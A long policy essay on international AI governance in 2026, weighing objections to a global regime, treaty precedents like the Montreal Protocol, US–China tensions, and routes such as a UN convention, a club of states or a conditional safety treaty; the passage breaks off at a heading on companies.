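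The June order against Anthropic is the best evidence for this reply. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, recalls that the US government made two of America's most capable models unavailable worldwide for 18 days. People in other countries had no vote on that decision.

The fear of authoritarian influence also needs qualifying. Russia's deputy ambassador told the Security Council that states should decide on controls nationally and that any dialogue should proceed by consensus, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. This is surprisingly close to the American position. China is more open to international oversight, as long as it happens within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, notes that Trump's wish to leave AI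 "exactly where it is" differs even from Xi Jinping's view. But China's ambassador, Fu Cong, stressed that every country should be free to choose its own AI technology. A body run by consensus would be more likely to do too little about AI than to become a world government, although it could still make censorship look respectable.

How dangerous a global regime would be depends on its powers. The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect and report, but only states can punish the violations it finds. Even inspections can be misused. In the 1990s, American intelligence used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's government. An AI agency that could switch off data centres would be far more dangerous than one that only tested models, and the argument against a global regime is a good reason not to give one body both powers.

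### Rules written too early

People who think a global regime would come too early argue that nobody understands the risks well enough to write good rules, that international rules are hard to change once states have agreed on them, and that governments would gain more from what they learned by waiting than they would lose from the delay.

There is good evidence for the first two. The European Commission's original draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and legislators had to add some. Bad rules can also do harm after they are repealed. In the 1990s the United States let companies export only weak encryption. It dropped most of these limits by 2000, but in 2015 researchers discovered that many websites would still accept the old weak keys, so attackers could trick browsers into using them.

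Some experts add that talk of extinction makes good rules harder to write. In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic, said that AI developers believed their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Joelle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive who sits on the UN's scientific panel, replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful" and that scientists should work out what they know and don't know. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* also quotes the journalist Maria Ressa, another panel member, complaining that people treat AI either as the end of the world or as nothing much. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the chance of the world ending in 2030 at zero and called such warnings irresponsible, according to the Chinese edition of Global Times. Unlike Ressa, Barral and Huang work for companies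 that would gain from light regulation.

An older criticism is that extreme risks distract governments from present harms. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues argued in 2023 that politicians should deal with exploited workers, stolen data and synthetic media rather than imaginary digital minds. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants worry more about it but no less about immediate harms. Diplomats have limited time, though, so negotiating about superintelligence leaves them less time to deal with problems such as fraud.

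Few of these critics oppose regulation as such. Bender and Gebru wanted rules on transparency and accountability. At the September event, Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, distinguished what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly" extrapolate, and asked for a global discussion that was honest about both. Two days later he called on governments to license frontier AI.

Whether waiting is wise depends largely on how easily governments can undo a mistake. Suppose some AI risk has a one in five chance of being real. If it is real, it would cause $100 billion of damage, which a rule costing $1 billion a year for ten years would prevent. A year of research would settle whether the risk is real, but if it is, there is a probability w that the damage happens during that year.

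- A rule that governments can't repeal costs $10 billion, whatever the research shows.
- A rule they can drop after a year costs $10 billion if the risk is real and $1 billion if it isn't, or $2.8 billion on average.
- Waiting costs nothing if the risk isn't real. If it is, waiting costs 100w for the damage plus 9 for the later rule, so the average is 20w + 1.8, in billions.

Waiting is better than the permanent rule when w is below 41 per cent, but it is better than the temporary rule only when w is below 5 per cent. These numbers are invented, but a rule that expires unless states renew it needs much less evidence to justify it than a permanent one.

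Waiting also has a drawback that this calculation leaves out. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, observed in 1980 that a technology is easiest to change while it is new, when nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, too many people depend on the technology to change it easily. International rules take years to negotiate, so a government that waits for certainty will act late. CNA's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026) reported that the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, sent a letter to countries and AI developers in September urging them to act quickly on "unprecedented risks".

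### Protection for the leaders

A set of rules can make an industry safer and still suit its biggest companies very well. The argument goes like this:

1. Tests, lawyers and security cost about the same for a small developer as for a large one.
2. The leading companies know most about the technology, so they have the most influence over the rules.
3. Less competition leads to higher prices, slower progress and fewer people in control.

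The first premise follows from arithmetic. If a licence costs $20 million, a developer with $40 billion in revenue spends 0.05 per cent of it, while one with $100 million spends 20 per cent. European privacy law had a similar effect. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors soon after the law took effect in 2018. They mostly dropped small suppliers, and the market became 17 per cent more concentrated. The overall effect faded by the end of that year, but it lasted in advertising, where Google and Facebook were strongest.

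Stokel-Walker gives some support for the second premise. Tony Oweke, who helped create the UN's scientific panel as an adviser to Kenya's UN mission, says AI companies have far more expertise than the governments that try to regulate them. A regulator that has to ask OpenAI how its models work may end up with rules that suit OpenAI. Bengio's licensing proposal, described in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026), is particularly open to this objection because a newcomer couldn't operate without a licence.

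Countries can make the same complaint. Jaswant Singh, then an adviser to India's prime minister, called the Non-Proliferation Treaty's exception for five nuclear powers "nuclear apartheid" in 1998, shortly after India tested its own nuclear weapons. A treaty that froze AI development at today's level would likewise leave the United States and China ahead. Fu Cong warned the Security Council about major powers that seek "digital hegemony" and push other countries to take sides. He recommended open-source models instead, which also benefit China.

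The American alternative is open to the same objection. Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that at a Washington summit in June, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, asked countries to seek "innovation sovereignty" through partnerships among free-market economies. Helberg argued that they shouldn't try to rebuild whole technology supply chains at home. His advice makes economic sense, but following it would leave most of the supply chain with the countries that have it now.

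A rule can avoid most of this harm if it applies to dangerous abilities and not to everyone who trains a model. A small company building a translation tool would then need no licence, but one whose model could help design a virus would, rightly, need the same safeguards as Google. A limit on speed would probably help newcomers. If the leader has to wait three months before building on its newest model, and a rival six months behind doesn't, the rival can halve the gap. One reason for governments to set the limit is that customers may suspect leaders who agree to slow down of wanting to compete less with one another, as chatbot subscribers allege in their lawsuit.

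### The cost of delay

Trump told the General Assembly that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution". Anyone who believes that about AI must also believe that a year's delay would mean losing enormous benefits. The argument against a global regime then needs only two more premises, that the regime would cause delay and that the delay wouldn't prevent something worse.

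The possible losses from delay can be roughly estimated. If AI added one percentage point a year to economic growth, a one-year delay would leave world output permanently about 1 per cent lower. With output at $120 trillion, that is $1.2 trillion a year. About 62 million people die each year. If AI could eventually prevent a quarter of these deaths, each year of delay would mean 15.5 million more deaths.

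The same figures give the reduction in risk that would justify the delay. 15.5 million is 0.19 per cent of the about 8.3 billion people alive. If only people alive today are counted, a year's delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the risk of human extinction by more than 0.19 percentage points, say from 5 per cent to 4.8. Counting future generations would make the required reduction much smaller. Someone who counts only people alive today and puts the risk at one in 10,000, or 0.01 per cent, will reject the delay, because it couldn't reduce the risk by 0.19 points.

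Nick Bostrom gives a stronger version in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Everyone alive today will die without radical advances in medicine, so Bostrom compares superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who would otherwise die. If AI could add centuries to people's lives and not just prevent some early deaths, each year of delay would do much more harm, and people alive today could rationally accept a considerable risk to avoid the delay. But even Bostrom's argument allows a short pause once developers have the dangerous system and can study it.

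Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, rejects the premise that rules cause delay. According to *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026), he told the UN that a fast car needs good brakes, and that shared rules allow everyone to "move faster and more effectively". Miliband similarly argued that countries would get AI's full benefits only with regulation. The comparison with brakes is helpful but doesn't prove much, since some rules on AI would block development. Balakrishnan also thought it was too late to call for a halt, so his proposal would probably cause little delay.

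Nuclear power offers better evidence, and it supports both sides. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down all its reactors and electricity prices rose. Matthew Neidell and colleagues estimated that people in Japan's largest cities used less heating as a result, and that about 1,280 more of them died by 2014. Excessive caution caused these deaths, but it followed an accident that a higher sea wall might have prevented. The same accident led Germany to close its reactors permanently. A serious AI disaster could lead to a similar reaction, which would delay AI much longer than two or three months of testing would.

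### The record of other treaties

Critics can accept that AI is dangerous and that a careful agreement would be harmless, and still expect the agreement to achieve nothing. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman and colleagues, 2022) provides the main evidence. It tests whether treaties change outcomes, which is a stricter test than whether states obey them.

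Steven Hoffman, a scholar of global health law, wrote for Democracy Without Borders that the work took ten years. The team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects. They then combined the estimates from the 82 better studies in a meta-analysis.

Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security mostly did not, and some may have done harm. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that the Convention on the Rights of the Child probably led to a rise in child labour. The treaties that worked did so mainly by changing what governments regarded as normal, not through slow legal processes.

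Enforcement was the only feature of treaty design that seemed able to improve results outside trade and finance, so Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* recommends it to policymakers. This is bad news for AI agreements, because the Paris Declaration has no enforcement and most proposals have very little.

The study has several limits, and some of them matter a great deal for AI:

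- States choose which treaties to join. A government may sign because it already behaves well, which makes the treaty look effective, or because it has a serious problem, which makes it look useless. Statistical adjustments correct for this only partly.
- Researchers usually compare members with non-members, or a country before and after it joins. Every UN member except the United States has ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child, so there is hardly anyone left to compare with.
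- If a treaty changes behaviour everywhere, including in countries that didn't join, such a comparison finds no effect.
- The 224 studies cover only a tiny part of the more than 250,000 treaties in existence, and probably the best-known ones.
- Few treaties outside trade and finance have real enforcement, and states may accept it mostly when they already intend to comply.

The success of an AI treaty would also be hard to measure, because its most important result could be a disaster that never happens. Standard methods are much better at measuring accident rates or pollution levels than a catastrophe that might have occurred once in 50 years.

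The finding is still a good reason for low expectations, but it doesn't show that a treaty fails because its subject is security or the environment. In a trade agreement, each side receives something valuable and can withdraw its own concessions if the other side cheats. Other treaties could copy this advantage. An AI agreement that exchanged chips for limits would have it, even if diplomats called it a security treaty.

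### The Montreal Protocol

One environmental treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, has already succeeded on a large scale. It restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30* credits it with phasing out 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances worldwide, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040.

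The protocol also shows that governments need not wait for certainty. States signed it two years after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer, and before researchers had agreed on its cause. The original text required only a 50 per cent cut in CFCs over about 12 years. When the evidence became stronger, the parties moved to a complete phase-out. A two-thirds majority could tighten existing limits for every member without new ratifications, so the parties could start cautiously and strengthen the rules later.

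| Condition | CFCs in 1987 | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Yes; one company, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply | Yes; a few developers, and even fewer makers of advanced chips |
| Agreement on the harm | A measured hole in the ozone layer and a known link between ultraviolet light and skin cancer | Documented incidents, but wide disagreement about the worst risks |
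| Substitutes | Companies could develop them within a few years | None that does the same work without the dangerous abilities |
| Visible cheating | Anyone can measure the gases in the air | Most violations would happen inside data centres |
| Self-interest of the leading state | American officials calculated that the United States would gain even if it acted alone | The American government expects to lose its lead |
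| Cost of staying out | Members stopped trading the chemicals with non-members | A ban on chip exports could work similarly while few countries make good chips |

AI meets the first condition and could meet the last for a few years. The biggest difference is the lack of substitutes. DuPont could stop making CFCs and sell something else to the same customers, and the treaty helped the company by closing the market to cheaper rivals. OpenAI has no safe product that would replace a frontier model.

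Being able to detect cheating also made a great difference. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas had been rising for several years, and by 2019 they had traced much of the increase to two provinces in eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions soon fell. The scientists found the problem without inspecting any Chinese factories, but detecting violations of an AI treaty would often require on-site inspections.

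### Objections to any regime and to particular designs

Two objections count against any regime. The first is Trump's claim that no international body should have a say over American AI. That position leaves nothing to negotiate, although his government agreed in September to an incident channel with China. The second objection, that treaties have a poor record, is more useful because it lowers the expected benefit of any agreement, especially one without enforcement.

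The other arguments apply mainly to particular designs. Fear of concentrated power is a reason not to create a central agency that can license models and shut them down, but it doesn't rule out a shared incident register. The argument about early rules is strong against a permanent limit on computing power but weak if the limit expires after two years. Requiring every developer to hold a licence would protect the leading developers, while requiring a safety test only for the most dangerous models would do so much less. Delay is the best objection to a long halt, but it hardly applies to a ban on designing biological weapons.

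It is harder to satisfy all the critics at once, because Hoffman and colleagues' results suggest that a regime needs enforcement to work, but enforcement is what makes it dangerous in the wrong hands. Trade law offers a compromise. The World Trade Organization cannot force a country to follow its rules, so when one breaks them, the organization authorises the injured country to retaliate. States in an AI regime could similarly withhold chips or access to models from a member that cheated, without giving a central agency the power to cut off members itself.

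A global regime would suit powerful countries best. In 2007 the World Trade Organization allowed Antigua and Barbuda to retaliate against the United States, by up to $21 million a year, over American restrictions on online gambling. The threat was far too small to make the United States lift its restrictions.

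## Political obstacles and the routes around them

No group of small states could make the United States join an AI regime, just as Antigua could not make it change its gambling laws. American reluctance is only one political obstacle. The United States and China distrust each other, other states have joined competing groups, treaties take years while AI models change in months, and few governments have much control over AI companies.

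### The United States and China

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping held hands and hugged briefly when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, but they did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls, as Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). The United States had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips just before the meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought these limits could test the truce between the two countries.

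The same talks covered about $60 billion of tariff cuts and more Chinese purchases of American farm goods. A bargain over AI is much harder because neither government knows what it would lose by falling a year behind, whereas each can estimate what a tariff cut will cost it.

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said in New York in September that China does not intend to fall behind again, Garekar reports. He said this was because China missed the Industrial Revolution and then suffered more than a century of "humiliation and unequal treaties". A government that thinks this way would see a treaty freezing AI at today's level as another unequal treaty, because the United States is ahead. The US government would probably object just as strongly to a treaty that let China catch up.

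A dispute over distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, has added to the distrust. On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is not in itself illegal, and developers routinely use it to turn their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use to build competing models. Neither company offers its models in mainland China, so a Chinese developer that wants millions of answers usually has to hide its identity. In February Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

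In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

If Chinese developers depend mainly on copying American models, an American pause would let them catch up but not get far ahead, because they would run out of better models to copy. The United States could then be more cautious than it claims. If copying is only one factor, China could overtake the United States during the pause. The more Chinese progress depends on copying, as Washington alleges, the weaker Washington's argument that slowing down would hand China the lead.

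The two governments could perhaps settle the dispute by banning the false accounts and leaving the technique alone. China would not have to admit to theft, and American companies already try to detect such accounts. A ban would not cover answers that somebody obtains honestly and passes on. But it would remove an accusation that makes joint testing very hard to propose, because no American company will willingly open its models to inspectors from a country it suspects of copying them.

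### Competing groups of states

Most other governments haven't clearly aligned with either power. The table compares three AI governance groups, one led by China and two by European governments, along with Pax Silica, an American-led group focused on supply chains.

| Group | Organiser | Members | What they have accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China | 38 states by August 2026 | Cooperation and training, with no duty to test models |
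| Call for Control | Norway and Finland | 21 countries by 22 September, with the European Commission | A request for mandatory tests, shared incident reports and possibly a new institution |
| Paris Declaration | France | 9 states, with companies and research bodies | Mostly promises about testing and disclosure, none legally binding |
| Pax Silica | United States | 24 signatories, including the European Union | Non-binding cooperation on chips, AI and rare earths |

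About 60 states, less than a third of the UN's members, belong to at least one of the first three groups. The United States and India belong to none of them. No state appears to have both joined the Chinese-led organisation and signed the Paris Declaration, while five states have signed both the Paris Declaration and the Call for Control.

A few countries belong to more than one group. Kenya and South Africa joined the Chinese organisation and signed the Call for Control. Kazakhstan also joined the Chinese organisation, and was one of ten new partners that entered Pax Silica in June, according to Tanner and colleagues. The Netherlands belongs to all three groups that China does not lead.

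The Carnegie Endowment warned in 2024 that such a patchwork encourages "forum shopping", in which a dissatisfied government turns to a friendlier body or sets up a rival one. A government that dislikes a safety test can cite its membership of a group that doesn't require one.

But these memberships don't yet conflict. Nothing China has announced about its organisation would stop Kenya from sending Norway an incident report, and Kenya could propose the same reporting form in Shanghai. The division would be much more serious if Washington carried out its reported plan to make countries choose between the two camps, because the countries best placed to carry ideas between them are those that belong to both.

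### Governments and AI companies

A treaty binds states, which then have to make their companies obey. The American government can do this when it wants to, as it showed in June by cutting off foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models with a single order. Chinese regulators can block a service from the market. Most other governments have no frontier developer to regulate and can only threaten to close their markets, which would also hurt their own citizens.

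These governments increasingly include the companies in negotiations. In June, France brought executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to a working lunch with G7 leaders, which Tanner and colleagues describe as unprecedented. In July, the UN's telecommunications agency helped launch a commission of roughly 44 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. Governments need the companies' knowledge to write rules, but relying on their help makes it harder to impose those rules on them.

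Under the G7's voluntary Hiroshima AI Process, developers publish reports on how they manage risks. Officials updated the scheme in May, but the G7 leaders didn't mention it in their June texts.

Even a government with considerable power over AI companies may not use it to make AI safer. Three days after Trump signed the executive order on frontier models, he signed a memorandum on AI in national security. It directs agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. The United States has restricted models it thought dangerous while discouraging some of the limits that developers set for themselves.

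Few countries have frontier developers, so laws in two or three of them would cover most of the industry. Other countries can't pass those laws, so a regime needs either the consent of the host governments or enough pressure to obtain it.

### Treaties and the speed of AI

The climate treaties are the usual model for a framework convention. States adopted the climate convention in May 1992, but the detailed Kyoto Protocol didn't enter into force until almost 13 years later. The last column applies the same pace to a hypothetical AI convention adopted in May 2027, when the UN's second dialogue on AI meets. That date is very optimistic, since states haven't begun to negotiate a convention.

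| Step | Climate | AI at the same pace |
|---|---|---|
| States adopt the framework convention | May 1992 | May 2027 |
| The convention enters into force | March 1994 | March 2029 |
| States adopt a protocol with binding limits | December 1997 | December 2032 |
| The protocol enters into force | February 2005 | February 2040 |
| The limits begin to apply | January 2008 | January 2043 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately and substantially slow down. The Free Press Journal reported in October that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects AI with the full range of human mental abilities within two to three years. Even if these forecasts are five years too early, a protocol adopted in December 2032 would come too late to prepare for such systems.

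The UN's scientific panel estimated that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. If that continued, agents would be handling tasks 9 to 45 times as large by the time the framework convention entered into force, 22 months after its adoption. A convention that described today's systems in detail would be out of date before it took effect. The case doesn't depend on forecasts of superhuman AI.

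The Kyoto Protocol's own rules caused part of the delay in its taking effect. It needed ratification by 55 states, including industrialised countries responsible for 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, with 36 per cent, refused to ratify in 2001. That made Russia's 17 per cent indispensable, and Russia did not ratify until November 2004, after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. A similar rule for AI based on computing power would be worse, because the United States has about 75 per cent of the capacity in the largest AI supercomputers and any threshold above 25 per cent would give it a veto.

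Other treaties have moved much faster:

| Treaty | Time from adoption or signature to entry into force | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | 15 months | Few producers, and a ban on trade with outsiders |
| Paris climate agreement (2015) | 11 months | Countries set their own targets, and the United States and China joined on the same day |
| Partial ban on nuclear tests (1963) | 2 months | Only three states had to ratify, soon after the Cuban missile crisis |
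| Early notification of nuclear accidents (1986) | 1 month | Only three states had to consent, soon after Chernobyl |

The two fastest agreements, the 1963 test ban treaty and the 1986 convention on notification of nuclear accidents, followed a serious fright and needed very few states to take effect. Both were also narrow. The 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests because the two sides couldn't agree on how to inspect them, and the 1986 convention covers only notification. Negotiators agreed on the text of the test ban in less than two weeks in July 1963, but five years of failed talks had already shown them where they disagreed. So governments could usefully draft an AI agreement before any disaster, even if they have no chance of adopting it yet.

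States can also apply a treaty provisionally while their parliaments consider it. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main set of world trade rules after the Second World War, took effect provisionally in 1948 and governed trade on that basis for 47 years.

### What the autumn summits agreed

The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) has 21 member economies, including the United States and China, so its texts show what both are willing to approve. Before hosting the 2026 summit in Shenzhen, China proposed a statement combining safe and trusted AI with wider use in health care, education and energy, according to EconoTimes' *China's APEC AI Proposal Puts Safety and Digital Access on Summit Agenda* (2026). The day before the leaders' meeting opened, Chen Xu, the Chinese chair of the preparatory talks, said members had reached an "important consensus" on AI, according to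 AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026).

On 19 November, APEC leaders adopted the *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (Xinhua, 2026), whose title mentions neither AI nor safety. Their main declaration, *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望* (APEC, 2026), describes cooperation in the forum as voluntary and non-binding. It encourages members to deal with data leaks, online fraud and deliberate misuse of AI, and supports market-driven policies. Its passage on innovation contains nothing about testing models, reporting incidents or losing control of AI.

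Officials at a forum in Chengdu in July had encouraged safety-first development and open-source models with strong safeguards (APEC, 2026). The leaders' declaration is a little less specific, although leaders have more authority to commit their governments.

The G20, a group of large economies that the United States chaired in 2026, was less interested in safety still. Before its ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, a White House official said that Washington would urge members not to create new bodies to govern AI, according to Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*. Canada wanted more attention to safety and public trust. On 2 September the ministers agreed on a statement with six themes, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) lists:

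- policies that favour innovation
- technology for opportunity and prosperity
- training for technical workers
- intellectual property and AI
- AI and technical standards
- industrial innovation and supply chains

None of the six is about safety, though technical standards could include tests. The ministers also adopted the Carolina Principles, which call for research, commercialisation and trusted adoption of new technology. As of early December, the leaders had not yet met. Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026) gives the summit dates as 14 and 15 December and lists "super intelligence" as a theme under innovation.

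The United States objects to new institutions, but existing ones could do some of the work. Stan reports that around the same time, the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators for the G20, told finance ministers that cyberattacks using AI were the most immediate threat to financial stability. The board could ask its members to collect reports of such attacks from banks in a common format. Washington might still object, but not on the grounds that this created a new regulator.

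### Four routes compared

Governments could try to get round these obstacles in at least four ways.

| Route | Who must agree | How soon it could bind | Commitments it could carry | Most likely cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN convention | A large majority to adopt it, then each state that it is to bind | About 2029, and later for detailed limits | All four, mostly in general terms | The United States or China stays out, or the text requires very little |
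| Club of willing states | A handful of governments | One to three years | Sharing information and converging rules; some benefits; dual-use risks in members' own markets | Frontier developers work elsewhere, or Washington retaliates |
| US–China deal | Two governments | Months for a treaty-like text; at once for a political promise | Dual-use risks and incident reports | Another dispute, or doubts about cheating |
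| Companies first | A few developers | At once as company policy; later as law | Sharing information and safeguards against misuse | A competitor refuses, or a signatory changes its mind |

### A UN convention

Balakrishnan proposed the first route to the General Assembly on 26 September, asking states to consider "a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". He also wanted an institution to set common technical standards, and cited the UN's telecommunications union and the International Atomic Energy Agency as models. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also called for a common international legal framework. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a global governance system when he opened the Geneva dialogue in July.

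Balakrishnan said that every state must have a meaningful stake, including those without advanced models or much money. This is the strongest argument for the UN. Governments that want computing power and training can ask for them there in return for their support, so a convention could cover the distribution of benefits as well as safety.

Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that his successor will inherit his proposals for an AI fund, a capacity-building network and a pledge on children's safety. Each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto a candidate for the job, so either the United States or China can block someone determined to regulate AI against its wishes.

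A majority can adopt a UN treaty without the most powerful states, but it can't make them join. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. It entered into force in 2021, but none of the nine countries with nuclear weapons has joined. Negotiating by consensus avoids that problem but may produce no treaty at all. UN talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014, and according to Hickok and colleagues, an expert group is still discussing a binding agreement.

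If the president treated the convention as a formal treaty, American consent would also require the votes of 67 of the 100 senators. In 1992 the Senate approved the climate convention, which contained no binding targets, within months. In July 1997 it voted 95 to 0 against any protocol that limited emissions from rich countries but not from developing ones such as China. The Senate would probably apply the same condition to an AI convention, approving it only if China accepted the same limits as the United States.

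Researchers in China and abroad have worked out a fuller design for the UN route. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) comes from an organisation based in Beijing, and became more widely available in November 2026. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance led the project with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University. Their design covers three problems:

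- Safety: states would try to anticipate major risks, including malicious use, although the technology changes quickly.
- Inclusiveness: all countries would have an equal chance to develop AI and a voice in governing it.
- Responsibility: governments, companies and other groups would have defined roles, so that each knows what it has to do.

The design treats unequal development as an obstacle to safety, because countries with different needs have different priorities. This matches the UN's consultations, in which governments ranked capacity-building first. The design also describes export controls as part of a zero-sum approach that leaves less room for cooperation, and the United States would not sign a text that says this. The contributors include Alibaba's cloud business, Tencent and MiniMax, but no leading American AI developer.

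The World Internet Conference shows urgency by citing a rise in recorded AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. The figures come from an OECD monitor that finds incidents in news reports, so some of the increase reflects more people using AI and more journalists writing about it. The figures are reasonable evidence that incidents have become common, but not a reliable measure of how much more dangerous AI has become.

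### A club of willing states

A smaller group of countries could start without waiting for either superpower, as happened with the ban on anti-personnel landmines. In October 1996 Canada invited governments to negotiate a treaty. They signed it 14 months later, and it entered into force in March 1999, although the United States, Russia and China stayed out. More than 160 states eventually joined, and some countries that did not join still stopped exporting mines.

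The treaty became harder to keep once members felt threatened by a country outside it. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Finland and four other states bordering Russia or its ally Belarus withdrew, and Finland's withdrawal took effect in January 2026. Finland is also one of the leaders of the Call for Control. An AI club that limited its members' models might similarly lose members if outsiders became much stronger.

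AI clubs face a further difficulty because most of the computing power they want to control is in the United States and China. But other countries have customers, and some have parts of the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japan supplies essential materials. The Netherlands and Japan both signed the Paris Declaration. Using the supply chain as leverage against American companies would be risky, because ASML depends on American parts and the United States has already threatened countries over a shipping charge it opposed. Access to the European market is a safer source of leverage, and European law already uses it.

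The Conditional AI Safety Treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose could begin as a club, though it would need the United States to reach most frontier developers. It would work in four steps:

1. The parties agree on a threshold of training compute, above which a model needs close oversight.
2. A developer above the threshold undergoes audits of its model, its information security and the way it runs the company.
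3. An international network of AI safety institutes oversees the audits.
4. If the network finds the risk unacceptable, it can order a pause in development.

The conditional treaty allows AI development to continue as long as the risks remain acceptable, which makes it much easier to accept than a ban. It still leaves two hard choices. One is how much computing power should trigger regulation. Earlier proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set this threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousand-fold range. Several would add a higher threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory could train models.

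The other choice is who bears the burden of proof. Suppose auditors examine 100 models, find convincing evidence that 60 are safe and 5 are dangerous, and can't decide about the other 35. The network would pause 5 models if it had to prove danger, but 40 if developers had to prove safety. Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers on both sides. Luca Righetti wants tests whose results would persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous enough to justify a pause, while Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to supply positive evidence of safety.

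Current tests are better at showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability than at showing that it would help someone cause harm. A model that can't answer questions about biology is unlikely to help anybody make a biological weapon, but one that answers them well may still not help a beginner in the laboratory. The UK AI Security Institute has said that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe. Requiring proof of safety would therefore stop many models that are probably harmless, while requiring proof of danger would let some harmful ones through. Requiring proof of safety is easier to defend for a small set of extreme risks, such as an engineered epidemic, because the damage couldn't be reversed the way a mistaken pause could.

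The existing network of institutes is not ready for this role. It has narrowed its work to the science of measurement, China is not a member, and it has no power over any company. Each party would have to pass a law requiring its developers to obey a pause. A club could start with the audits, which need less trust and would give the institutes practice, and later add the power to stop development.

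### A deal between the United States and China

The United States and China control most of the computing power, and two governments can agree much faster than 193. Besides the incident channel and the understanding on military decisions that AsiaOne reported, their leaders agreed in November on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance. Neither government appears to have published any guardrails. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump*, the official Chinese account, mentions an agreement to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between the two countries. That plan could be a convenient place to put AI commitments in writing.

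The closest precedent is the September 2015 deal in which Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would use hacking to steal trade secrets for its own companies. Security firms recorded a large fall in Chinese attacks on American businesses, although it had begun before the agreement. By 2018, with a trade war under way, American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. The deal had no inspections, and the only penalty for breaking it was damage to relations, which no longer deterred cheating once relations were already bad.

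An AI deal would be vulnerable in the same way, so it should cover things each side wants even when the two are quarrelling, such as keeping criminals from stealing model weights or using AI to make biological weapons. A promise to limit the pace of development would be much more fragile, because each side would suspect the other of cheating and neither could yet check.

This route offers other countries little. Two rivals have no obvious reason to give Lesotho computing power as part of a deal with each other, and they might agree to keep the strongest models for themselves. They could also choose technical standards without consulting European and Indian companies. This objection applies less to a deal that covers only misuse and incidents, since everybody benefits from fewer attacks.

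### Companies first

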